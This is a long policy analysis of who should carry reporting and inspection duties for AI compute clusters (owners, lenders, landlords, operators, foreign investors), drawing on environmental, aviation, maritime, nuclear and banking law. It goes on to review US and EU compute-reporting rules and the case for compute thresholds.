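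Title to AI chips, custody of them, control over them and knowledge of their use can lie with four different companies. Suppose a leasing company buys 50,000 chips and places them in the building of a colocation company, a landlord that houses other firms' servers. A cloud company runs the chips, and a laboratory rents them to train a model. The leasing company has title, the landlord has custody, the cloud company has control, and only the laboratory knows what the training run is for. The leasing company's bank has none of the four, but it could acquire title and possession after a default.

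An investor or lender may also have a right to control a site that it has never used. For example, a lender may be entitled to replace the site's manager after a default, but it does not control the site while the borrower keeps paying. Statutes differ on whether an unused right counts as control, and few other drafting choices matter as much to investors.

US export controls show how a knowledge test works. Some controls impose strict liability, so a company can break the law without knowing it. *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) gives the example of unlicensed exports involving a company on the government's Entity List of restricted parties. Other controls apply only if the company has "knowledge", which legally includes awareness of a high probability that a violation is occurring. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and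 Security increasingly relies on this full definition. According to PYMNTS's summary of a later Morgan Lewis analysis, a certificate from the customer may not be enough when other facts look suspicious, and companies may need to examine a project's financing and how it allocates compute.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in a 2026 advisory, reposted on Mondaq, that data-centre landlords who merely hosted tenants' GPUs may have assumed export controls did not concern them. It advises them to know which GPUs are in the building, who owns and uses them, and what they are used for. A company outside the United States could face liability if restricted chips or sanctioned users are present, even through a sub-tenant. This is the view of a firm that sells compliance advice, but it shows that hosting alone is not a safe defence.

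### How other laws treat passive owners

The US hazardous-waste law CERCLA (the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act) can require anyone who owns or operates a contaminated site to pay for cleaning it up. Congress made an exception for creditors who hold title or similar rights mainly as security for a debt and take no part in management. The Justice Department quotes the exception's sponsor, Representative Harsha, who explained that the original definition had inadvertently included people who held title but did not run the facility.

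A federal appeals court read the exception narrowly in the 1990 Fleet Factors case, described in the law review article *Lender Liability*. It held that a creditor could be liable if its part in a borrower's financial management showed a capacity to influence how the borrower treated hazardous waste. Almost any bank with strict loan terms has some such capacity, so a bank worried about liability would have had a reason to ask for fewer rights over its borrower and to inspect less.

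Congress later rewrote the exception, and the U.S. Code now requires actual participation in management. Being able to influence the site's operations, or having an unused right to control them, does not count. A lender may write environmental conditions into a loan, inspect the site and demand a clean-up without losing its protection. While the borrower is still in possession, the lender loses that protection if it takes over decisions on environmental compliance or runs substantially all of the site's operations. After foreclosure, it may keep the business going if it tries to sell or re-lease the site as soon as commercially reasonable.

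The exception can also cover a company that finances equipment by leasing it, if the company did not initially select the equipment and does not control daily operations or maintenance. Some chip-owning SPVs might fit that description, but the law also requires the lender and the borrower to be unaffiliated. A founder of Valor, whose vehicles lease chips to xAI, sits on the board of xAI's parent company, so even if a compute-reporting law copied this exception, there might be dispute over whether it covered those vehicles. The definition still covers ordinary owners, including passive landlords.

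CERCLA is a poor model in two respects. First, a later owner can find contamination in the ground and pay to remove it, but a duty to clean up the site would achieve nothing after a training run, because the run leaves the chips as they were and the model's weights may be in another country. Second, CERCLA lets lenders continue the business after foreclosure, which is riskier with compute because a lender could finish a dangerous training run while still claiming to be a passive creditor.

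Aircraft owners have a simpler protection. Under the U.S. Code's *Limitation of liability* (2020), an owner, a secured creditor or a company that leases out an aircraft for at least 30 days is liable for injury or damage only when it has "actual possession or operational control" of the aircraft. Congress added the word "operational" in 2018, which presumably makes it harder to treat an owner's general influence over an airline as control. The pilots' association AOPA cautions, in *For the record out of your control*, that some courts may still disagree about how much the statute protects. Holland & Knight (2025) describe a case in which an aircraft's owner, sued under state law, argued that the federal statute overrode the claim.

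An aircraft has one crew at a time, so its operator is usually easy to identify. In a data centre, the landlord, the cloud company and the customer each control something different, so each could say that another had operational control. The aircraft statute limits only claims for injury, death and property damage, so a legislature could copy it for compute and still require owners to file reports.

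The shipping industry has a rule for identifying the company responsible for a ship's safety. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, drew up the *International Safety Management (ISM) Code* after accident investigations in the 1980s revealed serious management failures. The code, mandatory since 1998, places its duties on "the Company". This is the shipowner unless another party, such as a manager, has assumed responsibility for operating the ship and agreed to take over all the duties in the code. In that case, the owner must report that party's name and details to the government whose flag the ship flies. The U.S. Code's *Management of Vessels* defines the "responsible person" in nearly the same way.

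The owner is therefore responsible unless a named operator accepts the job. The Maritime Authority of the Cayman Islands' *Notice of Assignment of Responsibilities Under the ISM Code* (2022) is a one-page form that identifies the ship, its registered owner and the operating company. It remains in force until the owner or the company cancels it in writing. The operating company also needs a certificate, which the government checks every year and should withdraw after a major breach.

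A ship normally has one company responsible for operating it, whereas a large data-centre campus may contain several cloud operators, each with many customers. The ISM Code also transfers all the duties together, which would not work for compute because a cloud company cannot take over a laboratory's duty to explain what a run was for. A compute law could use the shipping default for the operator's duties and leave the developer's duties with the developer.

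Nuclear law is much stricter with owners. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Final Standard Review Plan on Foreign Ownership, Control, or Domination* (1999), every co-owner of a reactor must apply for a licence, even if another company will run the plant. El Paso Electric, for example, holds "possession-only non-operating interests" in the licences of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, and a change in who controlled those interests needed the commission's approval, according to its May 2026 order *In the Matter of Arizona Public Service Company*. The commission has been notified of even small changes among the plant's investors. In a 1988 letter, the law firm Keleher & McLeod told it that an affiliate of Chase Manhattan had moved its share of a sale and leaseback to three of its subsidiaries.

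The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Creditor regulations* let a lender take a mortgage over a reactor without individual approval, but the lender may not take possession until the commission issues it a licence or transfers the existing one. The commission therefore knows who will hold the plant before possession changes.

The comparison between reactors and compute fails mainly because of scale. Reactors are few, each needs a licence before it can run, and their dangers come from the plant itself. Most AI chips do work that no frontier rule is meant to cover, and companies replace them within years. Requiring a full licence for every part-owner would delay much harmless investment, although the ban on unapproved possession could be useful for very large clusters.

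Banking law requires disclosure of a company's owners without making them responsible for its conduct. A rule that the US Treasury adopted in 2016 requires a bank opening an account for a company to identify each person who owns at least 25% of it, and one person who controls it. The bank does not have to identify an owner below 25% who has no controlling role. A compute rule with the same threshold would miss Meta's 20% stake in the Hyperion venture, although Meta will run the site. It could also miss every investor in a fund with many small participants. Ownership percentages help to trace money, but a compute regulator also needs to know which company has the access logs.

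### Three possible rules

A legislature could assign duties only to the company that controls the machines, leaving passive owners with none. This would cost little and place the duties on a company that can carry them out. But because owners and operators write their own contracts, they could divide control so finely that no company clearly has it. Owners would also gain from knowing as little as possible.

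Under joint responsibility, the regulator could pursue either the owner or the operator for the whole of a breach, and the two would divide the cost between themselves. Neither could escape liability by blaming the other, and investors would have a reason to choose careful operators. But a fund could have to pay for conduct it could not see. It would ask for workload records to protect itself, which would spread a laboratory's confidential data among its financiers. Lenders would also charge for the risk, as they would have under the Fleet Factors test.

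The middle course leaves operation to the operator but gives the owner a few duties that it cannot delegate. "Cannot delegate" means that the owner may hire someone to do the work but remains answerable if it is not done. Three duties seem suitable:

- disclose who owns the asset and who operates it, and report any change
- bind the operator by contract to keep records and follow the rules
- admit inspectors to whatever the owner has the power to open

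According to the A&O Shearman briefing on Mondaq, European law already bars operators of data centres classed as critical infrastructure from transferring their resilience and reporting obligations to tenants.

| Case | Duties follow control | Joint responsibility | Owner keeps a few duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund whose SPV leases a campus to a laboratory | Laboratory owes everything | SPV also answers for the laboratory's breaches | SPV names its owners and the operator, and requires record-keeping and inspection in the lease |
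| Lender that repossesses chips | Lender owes nothing before it takes control | Lender is liable once it owns the chips, or earlier if the law counts security as ownership | Lender gives notice, preserves any records it receives and names the next user |
| Landlord hosting a tenant's servers | Landlord answers for power, cooling and entry | Landlord answers for servers it cannot inspect | Landlord names the tenant, reports power capacity and opens the building |
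| Foreign investor with a minority stake | Investor owes nothing unless its rights amount to control | Investor could owe the whole penalty for a small share | The company discloses the stake and the rights attached to it |

If duties followed control, the regulator's only source of information in the fund's case would be the laboratory it is trying to check. A notice from the SPV would add a second source at little cost. Its value would depend on what the SPV owns. If the SPV owns the chips, it knows how many it bought. If it owns only the buildings, as the Hyperion venture appears to, it can report the site's power capacity and the tenant's name but probably not the number of chips.

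The SPV's notice should go up the chain as far as a company or person that can direct the SPV. Passive investors in the fund, such as pension schemes, need not owe a duty of their own. Joint responsibility would be hard to justify here, because the fund's managers could not detect a false compute report without doing the auditor's work.

### Landlords and the terms of leases

Data-centre leases often leave landlords knowing less than ordinary landlords do. According to Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations* (2025), tenants often do not want their identity disclosed, and some set specific conditions for disclosing it to any third party. They also take on more of the maintenance than other tenants, which keeps the landlord's staff out of their space. Some try to prevent the landlord from selling the property to a competitor.

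These terms exist for good security reasons, but they conflict with Greenberg Traurig's advice that a host should know whose GPUs it holds and what they are for. A landlord can probably obtain the tenant's name and a list of equipment, but it cannot realistically confirm what a workload is for in a hall it may not enter. A reporting law could settle part of the conflict by requiring landlords to give the tenant's name to the regulator in confidence, even if the lease forbids it. Inspectors would also need a right of entry that binds the tenant, since a landlord cannot grant more access than it has kept for itself.

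Where the data centre owns the equipment and leases it to customers, Morgan Lewis's *Charting a Path to US Export Controls Compliance* (2026) recommends more detailed lease terms. These would set a process for decisions on equipment and name the party responsible for giving exporters the information and commitments they need to obtain licences. The terms have to remain useful long after delivery because export controls can apply throughout a chip's life, including when someone moves it within a country, stores it or disposes of it.

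A similar clause could pass compute-reporting duties down the chain. The SPV would require the operator to keep logs, the operator would require the same of a reseller, and the reseller would require its customer to identify itself. Every contract in the chain has to repeat the obligation. The SPV has no contract with the final customer, so it cannot enforce anything against that customer if the reseller leaves the obligation out.

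Contracts also shift the cost of a breach more easily than the duty itself. An operator can promise to compensate a landlord for any fine, but the regulator can still pursue the landlord if the law makes the landlord responsible, and the promise is worthless if the operator is bankrupt. Oracle's lease at Abilene runs for 15 years, so a rule that applied only to new leases would not cover some of the largest sites until about 2040. Legislators would have to write the essential terms into existing contracts or give the parties a deadline to amend them.

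### Lenders that repossess chips

A lender is most passive while the borrower keeps up its payments, which is also when the loan contract is most useful for oversight. The lender can make the loan conditional on accurate compute reports, ask for an annual audit and treat a serious breach as a default. CERCLA's current wording would be a good model for this stage because it protects lenders that set conditions and inspect. Congress could state that such terms do not make a bank an operator.

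If a borrower defaults and the lender repossesses 20,000 chips, the lender must decide whether to store them, sell them or pay a cloud company to keep them running. Stored chips perform no computation, so the only things to report are where they are and who holds them. If the lender sells the chips, it matters who will use them next. If the chips keep running, the company the lender chose to run them must hold the logs, check the customers and be able to stop a job.

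The lender's duties could therefore grow with what it does. It would notify the regulator before moving a large stock of chips, keep any records it received from the borrower and name the buyer. If it kept the cluster running, it would need an operator that had accepted the operating duties in writing, as under the ISM Code. Otherwise, the lender would be responsible for those duties itself. This is stricter than CERCLA, which lets a lender maintain business activities while it looks for a buyer, but milder than the nuclear rule, which would require the lender to get permission before taking possession.

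Delaying a sale would be expensive because chips lose value quickly as new models appear, and a lender that expected months of delay would lend less at the start. A short notice period, perhaps two weeks for the largest clusters, would give a regulator time to object to an alarming buyer without blocking ordinary sales. Nobody has tested such a period for AI chips, so two weeks is only an illustration.

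Existing export law creates some risk for lenders and their buyers. Greenberg Traurig notes that a company breaks the rules if it proceeds with a transaction knowing that an export violation has occurred or will occur. For example, a data centre would break them by knowingly buying GPUs exported without a required licence, even if the chips were already abroad. The US remote access rule of November 2026 also covers companies that possess chips in certain data centres. A lender would be wise to check the chips' export history before making the loan, while the borrower still has a reason to cooperate.

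### Foreign investors and minority stakes

Foreign ownership raises a different concern, because the investor may want technical information or influence for its government. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of US government agencies, can review foreign investments in US businesses, foreign acquisitions of them, and certain purchases or leases of property, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. This covers a foreign fund that buys control of a company owning an American data centre. It may also cover a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. Morgan Lewis's *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* (2026) treats CFIUS review as a central issue for these funds.

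CFIUS can review a minority stake that does not give control if the target is a "TID US business" (one dealing in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data) and the stake brings rights such as access to non-public technical information, a board or observer seat, or a part in important decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. A 5% stake with a board seat may therefore face review even though a 15% stake with no such rights does not.

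The regulation quoted by the Compute Law Blog covers businesses that produce, design, test, manufacture, fabricate or develop critical technologies. A landlord that only houses advanced chips does not obviously do any of these things, so a data centre does not automatically qualify because it contains them. Critical infrastructure or Americans' personal data may be firmer grounds for review, depending on what the site does and what its customers store there.

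Under President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025, CFIUS may by default refuse investments in sensitive sectors from China and other "foreign adversaries", according to Morrison Foerster's *M&A Annual Review 2025*. Dechert expects an easier path for investors from allied countries that can show they are independent of such adversaries. The Justice Department also restricts transfers of bulk sensitive data to countries of concern, and ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns* concludes that the department's rule would cover the sale of a data centre or of the company that owns it. The Commerce Department can act against risky suppliers of information technology, but by June 2026 it had issued no final rule specific to data centres, PYMNTS reports.

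Nuclear regulators have struggled with minority stakes for decades, and they have avoided a fixed percentage. Drafts of the Atomic Energy Act would have barred foreign ownership above 5%, but Congress dropped the figure. When a company asked in 1999 for a level of ownership that would always be safe, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused, pointing to the "perhaps limitless creativity" of corporate structures. For an applicant with a foreign parent and only part of a reactor, it considers:

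- the size of the share
- whether the applicant wants to operate the plant
- whether the companies share directors or officers
- whether the applicant would have access to restricted data
- who owns the foreign parent

The United States has since relaxed the foreign-ownership ban for reactors. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) exempts investors from 37 countries, which are India and every member except Turkey of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) confirmed that the rule would take effect on 7 July. The commission must still find that a licence would not harm national security or public safety. The law firm Pillsbury says that rights to information, consent, veto or removal can still raise concerns, and that funds with many investors are especially hard to assess.

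For compute, the company that receives the investment could file a list of its foreign investors and their rights. Investors would have no further duties unless they gained control. CFIUS cannot replace this register, because it reviews transactions and has no role when every owner is American. Its approval also does not show what the machines will be computing three years later, although CFIUS can attach lasting conditions.

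### An SPV that cannot pay a fine

Making an owner responsible achieves little if the owner is what economists call judgment-proof, with almost nothing that a regulator can collect. A special-purpose vehicle may be in this position even if it holds billions of dollars of chips, because its lender has first claim on the chips, the rent it receives goes to repay the loan, and its investors receive whatever remains.

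A simple calculation shows the effect on an owner that considers only money. The expected cost of breaking a rule is the chance of being caught multiplied by the amount the regulator can collect. Suppose compliance costs $20 million, the fine is $500 million and the chance of being caught is 20%:

- if the SPV can pay in full, the expected cost is 0.2 × $500 million = $100 million, so it complies
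- if the regulator can collect only $50 million, the expected cost is 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million, so it saves money by breaking the rule

Raising the fine to $1 billion would not change the second result. A guarantee from a richer company would, because that company would have to pay whatever the SPV could not. CERCLA already provides for guarantors, which it defines as people other than the owner or operator who provide evidence of financial responsibility for them. The guarantees in AI data-centre deals protect investors instead. SpaceX guarantees the payments that xAI owes to Valor's vehicles, and Meta has promised to compensate the Hyperion venture if Meta leaves early. As publicly described, neither promise would let a regulator collect money if the SPV broke a rule.

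A guarantee against every possible harm would defeat much of the purpose of an SPV, which is to limit what its investors can lose. Investors would demand higher returns or stay away. The guarantee can be much smaller if the SPV's only duties are to disclose, bind its operator and admit inspectors. It would need to cover the fine for a missing notice, while the operator and the developer would remain responsible for what they did with the machines.

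Insurance would be better suited to compensating victims than to paying fines, since many legal systems restrict insurance against penalties for deliberate wrongdoing. An insurer might inspect sites and charge careless owners more. But insurers have few past losses from which to price AI risks, and the damage from an extreme accident could exceed the limit of any policy. If the premium did not depend on the owner's conduct, insurance could even make the owner less careful.

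Controlling the next transfer of the machines may work better than either. A chip-owning SPV depends on being able to lease or sell the machines again when the first contract ends. If a regulator could hold up that transfer until the SPV had filed its missing reports, the delay would cost the investors and the lender money. The lender would therefore have its own reason to check that the reports were in order.

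## Reporting how much compute is used and for what

An owner or operator with a duty to report needs to know what the report should contain. Debates about AI data centres often run together three kinds of report, which hold different information and usually come from different companies:

- A capacity report declares that a cluster exists, where it is and how fast it can compute.
- A training-run report declares that a developer is training a model above a certain size, or plans to.
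- A resource report gives the electricity and water that a site uses.

Suppose a laboratory rents a campus with 100,000 H100s and trains a model there from March to June. The operator's capacity report would be the same whether the chips trained the model, ranked advertisements or sat idle. The laboratory's training-run report would identify the model but perhaps not the building where it was trained. The resource report would show that the site used a lot of power, but not what the power was used for.

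The US government planned to collect reports on computing capacity and training runs under a 2023 executive order. That order has been revoked, and later laws mostly require developers to report on the safety of their models. Reporting by data centres is growing, but it covers energy rather than compute.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, published in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to begin requiring reports. It relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from companies for national defence.

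The order applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to do so. These are large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The companies had to report:

- training under way or planned, and the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and possessed the model's weights, and how they protected them
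- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately look for dangerous or faulty behaviour

Under a separate duty, any company, individual or other organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report that fact, along with the cluster's location and total computing power, but not what the cluster was computing.

The order set temporary thresholds until Commerce wrote its own. A model counted if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre and linked by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, and if its theoretical maximum speed was 10^20 operations per second. The machines could be linked indirectly, for example through a third machine.

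The networking condition exists because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results. A warehouse of poorly connected chips can run finished models for users, since each small group of chips can run its own copy, but it would be very inefficient at training a large model.

The words "acquire, develop, or possess" covered more companies than a test of operational control would have. A special-purpose vehicle that bought the chips had acquired them, and the cloud company running them presumably possessed them. A landlord with custody of the servers might have possessed them too. The order had no exception for passive owners and no rule on which company should file if several qualified. That could have produced duplicate reports, but it would also have made it hard for an owner and an operator to each leave the filing to the other.

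### The proposed reporting rule of 2024

Commerce began with a mandatory survey, which it sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). The process had four steps:

1. Each quarter, a company would notify the bureau by email if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations, was acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October.
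2. The bureau would send questions, which the company had to answer within 30 days.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven to clarify one.
4. In later quarters with nothing new to report, the company would confirm that. After seven such confirmations in a row it could stop.

The six-month forecast was the most useful part for a regulator concerned with dangerous models. A training run of this size may take only a month, so a report filed after the quarter ends could arrive when the model is already finished.

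The bureau's questions had to cover the same topics as the order's list for developers: training and its security, model weights, red-team results, and other information on safety or national security. None of these topics was specific to clusters. The list omitted a cluster's location and total power, even though the order expressly required both. Because the list was a minimum, the bureau could still have asked for them. But for a company that held a cluster and trained no models, most of the required topics would have concerned models it did not have.

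The proposal also did not require companies to state the amount of compute used. A company had to identify a run as exceeding 10^26 operations, but unless the bureau asked, it did not have to say whether the total was slightly above that or ten times as much. A regulator could not have used the notices alone to add up a developer's compute or compare it with a cloud company's records.

The duty would have fallen on "covered U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, individuals in the United States and entities organised under American law, including their foreign branches. It would therefore have applied to an American company's own cluster in Norway. It is less clear whether it would have applied to a cluster held by a separately incorporated Norwegian subsidiary, or to one in Texas held directly by a foreign company with no American entity.

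The expected burden was light. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the survey. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The Defense Production Act would have kept the answers confidential.

The bureau justified the rule mainly by the needs of the defence industry. It argued that military suppliers were starting to build AI models into their products, so the government had to know which models existed, how reliable they were and whether an enemy could tamper with them. The questions therefore concentrated on models. Because this purpose was narrower than public safety, opponents could argue that a power to survey the defence industry did not extend to permanently monitoring AI development.

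### Converting the cluster threshold into chips

The threshold of 10^20 operations per second refers to theoretical maximum speed, so the calculation needs no assumption about utilisation. But neither the order nor the proposed rule specified the precision of the operations, and the number of chips depends on it:

- H100s at 16 bits: 10^20 ÷ 10^15 = 100,000 chips
- H100s at 8 bits: 10^20 ÷ (2 × 10^15) = 50,000 chips
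- Google's TPUv7 at 8 bits: 10^20 ÷ (4.6 × 10^15) = about 22,000 chips

The threshold referred to speed for "training AI", which presumably excluded number formats too coarse for training. But developers do train models partly in 8-bit arithmetic, so a company with 70,000 H100s could have argued that it was above or below the threshold, depending on whether it used the chips' 8-bit or 16-bit speed. Stating the threshold in total processing performance, which is about the same at either precision, would remove this ambiguity. A threshold of 1.6 billion for the whole cluster would mean 100,000 H100s at either precision.

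The proposed rule removed one ambiguity in the order by specifying speed "without sparsity". Some chips can skip certain multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the resulting speed, which can be twice as high. A company reading the order could not have been sure which figure to use.

Commerce also proposed raising the minimum networking speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some older or cheaper clusters, and dropping the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. Several buildings on one campus could then have counted as one cluster. It is less clear whether two distant sites could have, because the links between them had to be "data center networking". An owner could also have put a slower link between two halves of a cluster and treated them as two clusters, although this would have made training across both less efficient.

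The cluster threshold was high relative to the training threshold. At 40% utilisation, 40,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 72 days. The developer would have had to report that run, but the company holding the chips would not have had to report its cluster, so the government would have had nothing to check the developer's report against.

### What remained after the revocation

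President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which ended the instruction to collect either kind of report. The proposed rule had not taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy, still listed the rule as unfinished in November 2024, and FR Tracker's *Docket No. 240905-0231* (2024) shows the September proposal as the only document in its docket.

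The proposal cited the revoked order as part of its authority, but it also cited the Defense Production Act and an older executive order on defence resources. A later president could therefore require similar reports without a new statute, as long as Congress keeps the Act in force. But a scheme that depends on an executive order can end as quickly as this one did, so it is a poor basis for duties that owners would have to write into 15-year leases.

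### Laws that apply to developers

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in 2025. It covers developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations. According to a legal briefing on JD Supra, developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, have additional duties. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. These reports do not have to state how much compute was used in training, and a company that only owns or runs a data centre has no reporting duty under the law.

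*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the approach as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. California can still choose which companies the rules should cover, and that choice would be easier if the state had compute figures. At present, a developer decides from its own records whether a model has passed the frontier-model threshold of 10^26 operations, and a developer that puts the total at 9 × 10^25 has no frontier model to report.

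New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's example, according to Ziosi. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) treats all three laws as imposing obligations on developers. They would therefore not normally cover a landlord or cloud company unless it also trained a frontier model.

A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, might replace all three. It again applies to any entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above 10^26 operations. The word "initiated" makes a laboratory responsible even when it rents the machines used for training. The cloud company supplying the machines would probably not count as having trained the model, though the bill does not say so expressly.

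The bill adds two tiers based on money, both measured over the previous 36 months and including affiliates. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out what each would owe:

- every frontier developer would publish a report on a new model's capabilities, intended uses, restrictions and risk assessments
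- a large developer would also register with the Commerce Department, publish a risk framework and pay for an independent audit each year
- a very large developer would also hire a licensed verification organisation, with access to its unredacted records at any time

The summary does not mention a compute figure in these reports or any duty for data centres. The verification organisation might be able to use its access to examine compute logs, but its task would be to judge whether the developer manages catastrophic risk adequately, and it would have no similar right to see a cloud company's records.

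The bill would also stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Since this wording covers duties on developers, a state might still be able to make data-centre owners declare their capacity. A company that both develops models and runs its own cluster would probably challenge such a law.

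LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, who introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. It went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, the science committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that in September the bill's lead sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said it might become part of a larger package ready for a floor vote in December.

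The EU's AI Act goes further on compute figures. Companies providing general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that includes training compute, training time and known or estimated energy consumption, and must give it to the EU's AI Office on request. Free open-source models are exempt unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will.

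This is the closest that any of these laws comes to a report on compute use, but the figure is for each model and excludes a developer's other compute, such as inference for customers or research that leads to no released model. The duty falls on the developer rather than the data-centre owner. The Act affects data centres indirectly, by requiring developers of systemic-risk models to protect the physical infrastructure as well as the model. A laboratory that rents its machines can protect that infrastructure only through its contract with the operator.

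| Measure | Who reports | Trigger | Compute figure | Duty on the holder of a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers; anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a large cluster | 10^26 operations; 10^20 per second | Cluster's total computing power | Declare the cluster, its location and power |
| Proposed rule of 2024 (never final) | US persons | Same figures, with faster networking | None unless the bureau asked | Quarterly notice, then answers to questions |
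| California's SB 53 (in force) | Developers | 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Developers | 10^26 operations; extra duties by revenue and spending | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation for most models; notice at 10^25 FLOP | Training compute for each model | None directly |

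### Reports on energy, water and ownership

Governments already collect detailed information from data centres for another purpose. Since 2024 the EU has required sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report each year on things such as energy and water use, waste heat and share of renewable power. That threshold is very low for AI, since 500 kilowatts would run only around 400 H100s.

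Proposals in the United States have the same emphasis. H.R. 9183 covers energy reporting by sites above 50 megawatts, and the Data Center Oversight Act would add disclosure of who owns a site. The data-centre provisions in the Great American AI Act, the draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, concern energy efficiency, according to DLA Piper.

A 50-megawatt threshold would include some sites that the Commerce rule would have missed. A 50-megawatt site that used all its power for H100 systems could run about 39,000 chips, short of the 100,000 needed to reach 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. Those chips could still complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 74 days. A regulator that received energy reports from every such site would have a reasonable list of places to look for large training runs.

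Annual energy reports would not show whether a training run had happened. In the worked example, 100,000 H100s running for 29 days at 128 megawatts use about 89 gigawatt-hours. A site that draws 100 megawatts all year uses 876 gigawatt-hours, enough energy for nearly ten such runs, and its annual total would look much the same if it had only served customers. The reports would also arrive too late for anyone to intervene.

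Ownership disclosure would help a regulator find the investors behind a site. But at a campus like Hyperion, the regulator could not tell from the owner's name alone whom to contact about access logs. The disclosure form would also need to list the operator and the owner of the chips.

Extending these forms may be the easiest way to restore capacity reports. A site that already reports its power demand could add the number and type of its AI chips, their combined peak speed and the name of the company that controls access to them. The main difficulty would be secrecy, because the regulator would have to keep the added answers confidential even where it published the rest. Local residents have good reason to see how much water a site uses, but a list of the largest chip stocks and their exact locations would help thieves and saboteurs.

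Malaysia's November 2026 plan for disclosing chip imports focuses on hardware. Import records can show how many chips entered a country and who imported them, which would give a regulator an independent check on what data centres declare. The records become less reliable as owners move or resell the chips, and they don't show how the chips are used. Still, a country with many foreign-owned data centres may find them easier to collect than reports from companies whose headquarters and customers are abroad.

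### Compute thresholds as triggers

Most of these laws use a compute threshold to decide who has to report. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues give the fullest defence of this method in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. Like Sastry and colleagues, they start from the link between training compute and performance. They add that a developer can estimate the compute before training begins, and that others can verify it afterwards. Training at the frontier also costs many millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities, small companies and individual researchers.

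The strongest of these points is that compute can be estimated in advance. Testing for dangerous capabilities gives more relevant information, but it can't be done until a model exists. For a planned run, the developer can calculate the expected compute from the budget, number of chips and schedule. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want to use thresholds to select models for closer examination, and they accept that compute is an imprecise measure of how harmful a model may be.

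In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, a response from the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Omaar (2024) objected to the computing thresholds in the Commerce proposal. As the technology changes, a fixed threshold can include or leave out the wrong systems.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department judged that a threshold of 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. The number of models above that threshold is projected to reach around 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, according to a projection cited on JD Supra. A rule written for a handful of exceptional models could thus apply to hundreds within six years, many of them far behind the frontier by then. If each required a full safety report, regulators would spend much of their time on models that nobody considered dangerous.

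**Models below the threshold.** Better algorithms have the opposite effect. If the compute needed to reach a given capability halved every year, a model as capable as one that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would need about 6 × 10^24 in 2027, far below any American threshold and slightly below the European one. Distillation can produce a similar result more quickly. If a developer uses 10^27 operations to train one model and then 10^25 to train a smaller model on its outputs, a count of the smaller model's training compute leaves out the 10^27 operations on which it depends.

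A model's compute total also depends on which stages of training the law counts. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model on text and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The Commerce proposal applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, so the developer could have argued that these were two runs and that neither was reportable. The FRONTIER Act would count the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification, so the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the Act would cover the model.

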